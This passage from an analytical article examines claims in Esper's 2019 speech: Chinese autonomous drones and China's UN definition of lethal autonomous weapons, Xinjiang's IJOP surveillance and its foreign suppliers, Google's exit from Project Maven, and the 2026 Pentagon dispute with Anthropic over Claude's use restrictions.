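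The merged version soon spread beyond the press. Kania cited Defense One and wrote that Esper had warned of manufacturers selling the autonomous drones "to the Middle East". In December 2021, Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote in *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Esper had noted Ziyan's advertising of a fully autonomous Blowfish A3, though Esper had named neither the company nor the drone. The service briefs members of Congress, who could reasonably have taken a reporter's example for a finding by the defense secretary.

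### China's position at the United Nations

China told the UN in October 2019, less than two weeks before the speech, that the world needed a binding agreement on "fully-autonomous lethal weapons" to prevent "automated killing by machines". This looks hard to square with selling drones advertised as fully autonomous. But China used the term in a very narrow sense, which it had set out in a position paper in April 2018. The paper listed five characteristics:

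- Lethality: the weapon can kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Critics thought that almost no real weapon would meet this definition. Kania noted that no military seemed to want a weapon it could not stop. A weapon that kills indiscriminately would already be illegal, because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and thought a ban based on it would be "both unnecessary and useless". Sayler wrote that China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development, and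 that no other country defined them this way.

The Blowfish would be acceptable by this definition because it waits for an order, its operators can control it remotely, and it flies home afterwards. A drone that selected its own targets would also be acceptable if someone could switch it off. China could therefore support a ban and still sell weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

Allen suspected that the position was meant to win China good publicity without restricting its weapons programmes. Kania broadly agreed, but she also suggested that China's diplomats may have lacked a clear or agreed position, since the foreign ministry sometimes has little influence over military matters.

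The talks have since produced no treaty. In September 2025, 42 states called for urgent action to regulate autonomous weapons, but the UN forum works by consensus, so a single great power can block a decision (Creutz 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). In early 2026, China, the United States, Russia and Israel declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

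### Deliveries and use since 2018

The UAE probably did buy some Blowfish drones, but the evidence comes mainly from Ziyan. In April 2019 a company representative told Global Times that Ziyan's armed helicopter drones were operating in four unnamed countries in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Africa. Later that year, a spokesperson told Genty-Boudry that the military A3 "should be starting its deployment" with Emirati forces. However, the summary line of Genty-Boudry's article presented the deployment as already under way, as did Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019* (2019). None of these accounts includes a number of aircraft, a delivery date or confirmation from the buyer.

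Ziyan was still seeking business in the Middle East in 2026. It signed a ten-year agreement with AxisNova Technology, an Emirati company, to provide technical support and manage Blowfish operations there, according to Hannam's *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* (2026). A support contract suggests that Ziyan has some customers or expects them soon, but the announcement gave no sales figures. The UAE's defence ministry has meanwhile ordered 168 uncrewed helicopters of another make, ANAVIA, including surveillance and cargo models, according to Army Recognition's *UAE Orders 168 Unmanned Helicopters to Expand Autonomous Battlefield Operations* (2026).

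Ziyan has also promoted the Blowfish for civilian work. When it launched the A4 in 2024, it advertised missions including long-range mapping and cargo delivery, according to Macey's *Ziyan Unveils Next-Gen Multi-Purpose Unmanned Helicopter* (2024).

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an independently confirmed Blowfish delivery, its use in combat, an outside test of its autonomy, or sanctions on Ziyan. RFE/RL's *Chinese Drone Companies Targeted By Latest U.S. Sanctions* reported that the two Chinese companies the US Treasury sanctioned in October 2024 over drones Russia was using in Ukraine were an engine maker and a Shenzhen firm. Small secret sales could have escaped notice, and a customer would have little reason to publicise an autonomous attack.

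Other countries' slow progress is another reason to doubt Ziyan's advertising. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* concluded that, "despite the marketing noise", nobody had fielded a drone with true autonomy from end to end, and that Russia had come closest. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise found no public evidence that any country had used fully autonomous weapons in combat. Its definition excluded weapons whose operators still select the targets, which is close to the Pentagon's test, while CSIS's definition was stricter. If the Blowfish could pick targets within an area, it might have met the Pentagon's definition in 2019, as the decades-old Harpy already did. But it is very unlikely to have had "full autonomy" from end to end.

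## Chinese surveillance and the appeal to American companies

Esper's criticism of Chinese surveillance and his appeal to American companies are part of the same argument. He said Beijing can coerce Chinese companies and universities into supporting its AI work, while American companies may refuse to help the Pentagon. If they refuse, authoritarian governments may come to dominate military AI.

There is strong evidence that China uses surveillance technology to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang, and that outside companies have helped. Esper's conclusion is much weaker, because China's actions in Xinjiang are a good reason not to sell surveillance technology to Chinese police but have little bearing on whether a company should build weapons for the Pentagon.

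### How police in Xinjiang choose whom to investigate

The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data on Xinjiang's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published six months before the speech, explained much of how it works. The organisation had obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the IJOP, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app.

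The IJOP collects data from cameras and checkpoints, which record where residents go, and from "wifi sniffers", which pick up the identifying codes of phones and computers. Officials also visit homes or stop people in the street and enter details such as their height, blood type and the colour of their car. The system links these records to each person's national identity number.

It then looks for behaviour that the authorities consider abnormal, such as using too much electricity, driving a car registered to somebody else, or staying abroad "for too long". The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The authorities justify the system as counterterrorism, but most of this behaviour has no clear connection to terrorism.

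When the IJOP flags somebody, it sends officials an "investigative mission". The officials question the person or their relatives, sometimes search a phone, and record whether the person seems suspicious. Some of those flagged end up in "political education" camps.

It's unclear how much of this is AI. Human Rights Watch thought much of the system ran on simple if-then rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner, but the organisation could not examine the central system, which may do more advanced analysis. Some of the cameras recognise faces, and the app can check a face against an identity card. The IJOP needs a lot of human labour, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from keeping up with it. Esper's term "AI" therefore fits parts of the system better than the whole.

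Crude software still led to mass detentions. In the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) reported that the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week in 2017, and that the authorities detained most of them. Administrators gave residents risk scores, often out of 100, and deducted points for growing a beard or simply for being Uyghur. Cameras often misidentified people, and engineers once had to rush out a fix for a software bug so that hundreds of people wrongly marked as high-risk could be released. Yet according to Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, officers were told that "computers cannot lie".

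### What the United Nations found

In August 2022, the UN human rights office concluded that China had arbitrarily detained people on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that this "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity" (OHCHR, 2022). It also described a pattern of invasive electronic surveillance, which it thought was probably discriminatory.

The assessment relied partly on the Human Rights Watch study for its account of how the IJOP works, so it is not fully independent confirmation. But the assessment's interviews with former detainees were consistent with what the app's code had revealed. Some said the authorities had sent them to a camp because they had downloaded WhatsApp.

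Esper's figure of "more than a million" is harder to check. In 2018 a UN committee noted estimates of detainees ranging from tens of thousands to over a million, and OHCHR could not confirm any total. If Esper meant detainees, he chose the top of the range. But he spoke of people whom China "repressed" through surveillance, and for that group his figure was, if anything, too low, because the IJOP appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang, including about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

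China denies all of this. The Xinjiang government told Kang that there were no "large-scale human rights violations" and that it used surveillance against crime and terrorism without targeting any ethnic group. Beijing calls the camps vocational training centres and has told the UN that they are closed. OHCHR replied that the laws behind the camps remain in place, and saw signs that the authorities were shifting towards prison sentences.

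### The Entity List and the outside suppliers

On 7 October 2019, four weeks before the speech, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which it restricts American exports. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019) names 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies. Of the companies, Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras, while SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek specialise in AI. The other two are Meiya Pico, which recovers data from devices, and Yixin.

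The listing requires American exporters to apply for a licence to supply these organisations, but does not ban all business with them. For most goods, the department presumes it will refuse the licence. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

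Beijing accused Washington of "manufacturing an excuse" to interfere. Geng Shuang, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in a CSET survey of Chinese reactions, said, "There are no human rights issues in Xinjiang." The companies mostly played down the damage, and Meiya Pico told investors it could easily replace its foreign parts. Some Chinese commentators were less confident, because the country's AI companies depended on advanced American chips. One predicted a "very painful" adjustment that would eventually help Chinese chipmakers.

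Esper did not mention the listing or name any outside company, though Human Rights Watch had already reported that Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, supplied Xinjiang's police with DNA sequencers.

Kang later found many more suppliers, and American companies were by far the largest. Landasoft, a Chinese company that had once sold IBM's i2 police software, copied i2 to make the software behind the IJOP. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the United States imposed sanctions. IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and had no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's police. IBM and the other companies that responded said they had obeyed American export law.

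Esper had described outside companies as helping "inadvertently or tacitly", which understates the role of some of them. IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate pitched products directly to Chinese police, using Communist Party phrases such as "stability maintenance" in their marketing. Esper may also have overemphasized coercion. Beijing can probably compel Chinese companies to help, but Landasoft actively sought police contracts.

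American sales slowed considerably from 2019, after the sanctions and a public outcry, but continued. In 2025 Chinese police systems still depended on Nvidia and Intel chips, though Chinese companies had replaced some of the other American technology.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Secretary of Defense Esper Calls on Private Sector to Join Forces* (2019) interpreted Esper's warning against a "short and narrow sighted focus on economic opportunity" as a hint of further restrictions, specifically export controls on AI. That seems a stretch, because in the Department of Defense transcript the warning directly follows a sentence about allies buying Chinese 5G equipment.

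### Google, China and Project Maven

After reporting Esper's criticism of outside firms, Defense One added that Google had recently drawn criticism for partnering with Chinese researchers. Esper had not named Google, but a reader could easily conclude that he meant it, and he may have, since other senior figures had attacked the company openly. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then America's top military officer, warned that American companies' AI work in China would help the Chinese government control the population and help the Chinese military gain American technology.

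Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, answered this criticism at the same conference. He said Google limited its work in China to advertising and support for open-source software, while many of its competitors had significant AI operations there. He added that Google had learned a lot from a large cyberattack from China in 2010. But some of this restraint was recent. Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* reported that Google had been developing Dragonfly, a search engine that would have let Beijing censor and monitor its users, and said only in July 2019 that it had ended the work. Still, Google was not among the more than a dozen American companies that Kang named as selling technology to Chinese police or surveillance firms.

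Google's critics were also angry that it had stayed in China while leaving Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to sort through thousands of hours of drone video. Thousands of Google's engineers had protested against Maven and told their chief executive in a letter that the company should not be "in the business of war". Some employees resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it finished the remaining work in early 2019.

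Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven and now headed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sat beside Walker on stage. "It is not a weapons project," he said, and he blamed the dispute partly on Google's reluctance to discuss its role. That doesn't fully answer the staff's objections, since an engineer could understand Maven well and still object to it. The drones were unarmed, but Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* pointed out that the analysis could find targets for other forces to strike.

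Walker called the departure a decision about "a discrete contract", made while Google was writing its own AI principles. He said the company was working with Shanahan's office on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on detecting deepfakes. Google also wanted certifications that would let it handle more classified data. "We're eager to do more," he said. But Google would not work on weapons, where Walker said AI, a "nascent technology", needed great care, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*. Michael Horowitz, then a professor and later the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 weapons directive, thought the remarks showed "an evolution of thinking at Google".

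### Whether refusal would hand the lead to China

Esper presented a choice between cooperation with the Pentagon and authoritarian dominance. Google had already taken a third option by refusing weapons work while accepting other defence work, including cyber defence, which was one of the uses Esper had listed for AI. Most of the other uses he mentioned, such as predicting repairs and auditing the department's books, also involved no weapons.

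Part of his argument still stands. Building the tank software he described in the discussion, which sorts targets and turns the gun, is plainly weapons work, and Google would presumably have declined it. If all the best AI companies did the same, American weapons might fall behind.

But the refusals would have to be widespread, and the companies would have to be hard to replace. Shanahan said the Pentagon had gone to Google because it had the best people in machine learning, so losing the company did some harm. Yet the Pentagon was "very pleased" with what Google had delivered, and Maven continued after Google left. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and one of Google's harshest critics, told the Chinese outlet TMTPost that Google's departure did not signal a wider retreat by American companies, as CSET noted. Shanahan also admitted that the Pentagon put off companies that wanted to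 work with it, saying "we don't make it easy for them".

China's power to compel companies doesn't guarantee good technology either. The IJOP was central to policing in Xinjiang, but it had serious bugs and may have run largely on if-then rules. China's surveillance of the Uyghurs is therefore poor evidence that the country will build excellent military AI, though it could well do so.

### The dispute over American ethics

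Esper also presented the American military as a more ethical customer, pointing to the five principles that the Defense Innovation Board had just recommended. The few Chinese commentators who wrote about them were mostly unimpressed, according to CSET.

Li Zheng, a researcher at a think tank linked to China's main intelligence agency, wrote that none of the principles restricted lethal uses of AI. In his view, they were designed to coax the American public into accepting an AI-armed military. Yang Yuze, a newspaper columnist, called them "false ethics" because they conflicted with international calls for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. He added that they barely took into account the people such weapons would be used against. Neither writer was necessarily expressing the Communist Party's view, and two state-affiliated technology think tanks published neutral summaries.

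Li and Yang were right that the principles allow lethal uses, and Breaking Defense noted that the United States also opposed a broad ban on autonomous weapons. Li was less convincing when he contrasted the principles with China's opposition to the "militarization of AI", because the ban China favoured would have covered almost no real weapon. Yang's complaint about the victims was also too strong, because a weapon the military has tested properly and can switch off is less likely to kill the wrong people.

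Shanahan defended the American approach better than Esper did. The board had spent 15 months on the principles and held public hearings. "They're not doing it, and I don't expect they ever will," he said of China and Russia. His argument that American rules are more open to criticism is true whether or not those rules are especially strict.

The Pentagon adopted the principles in 2020, but outsiders have to trust it to follow them, and it does not always do so. The companies that supply the AI could provide one check by setting their own limits, but in January 2026 the Pentagon moved to remove that check.

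### From Google's pledge to the Anthropic case

By then the leading AI companies had largely accepted Esper's invitation. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledges not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. Esper had closed his speech with much the same argument. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

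The argument then moved from whether companies would work with the military to who would set the terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who holds Esper's old post under the new title of secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

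- **24 February:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

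Two courts have since disagreed about this. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude, but Lin blocked it from telling military contractors to cut unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

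On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. The court found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk in that supply chain. Anthropic was weighing its options, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The courts disagree about the risk, but under either ruling the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems.

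In 2019, Walker ruled out weapons work altogether, yet the head of the Pentagon's AI office sat beside him and praised Google's help. Anthropic later accepted military work but ruled out two uses, and it lost its place in the Pentagon's systems.

One important difference between the cases is that Google declined certain projects, whereas Anthropic restricted a product the military was already using. A commander has good reason to worry about depending on software whose maker can forbid a lawful use. One can also reasonably argue that an elected government should make such decisions, rather than a company.

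Still, the Pentagon had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors, so it could have bought AI for the two disputed uses elsewhere and kept Claude for everything else. If Esper was right that authoritarian governments gain when American companies stay away from the Pentagon, then the Pentagon also takes a risk when it turns away a company that wants to do most of the work.
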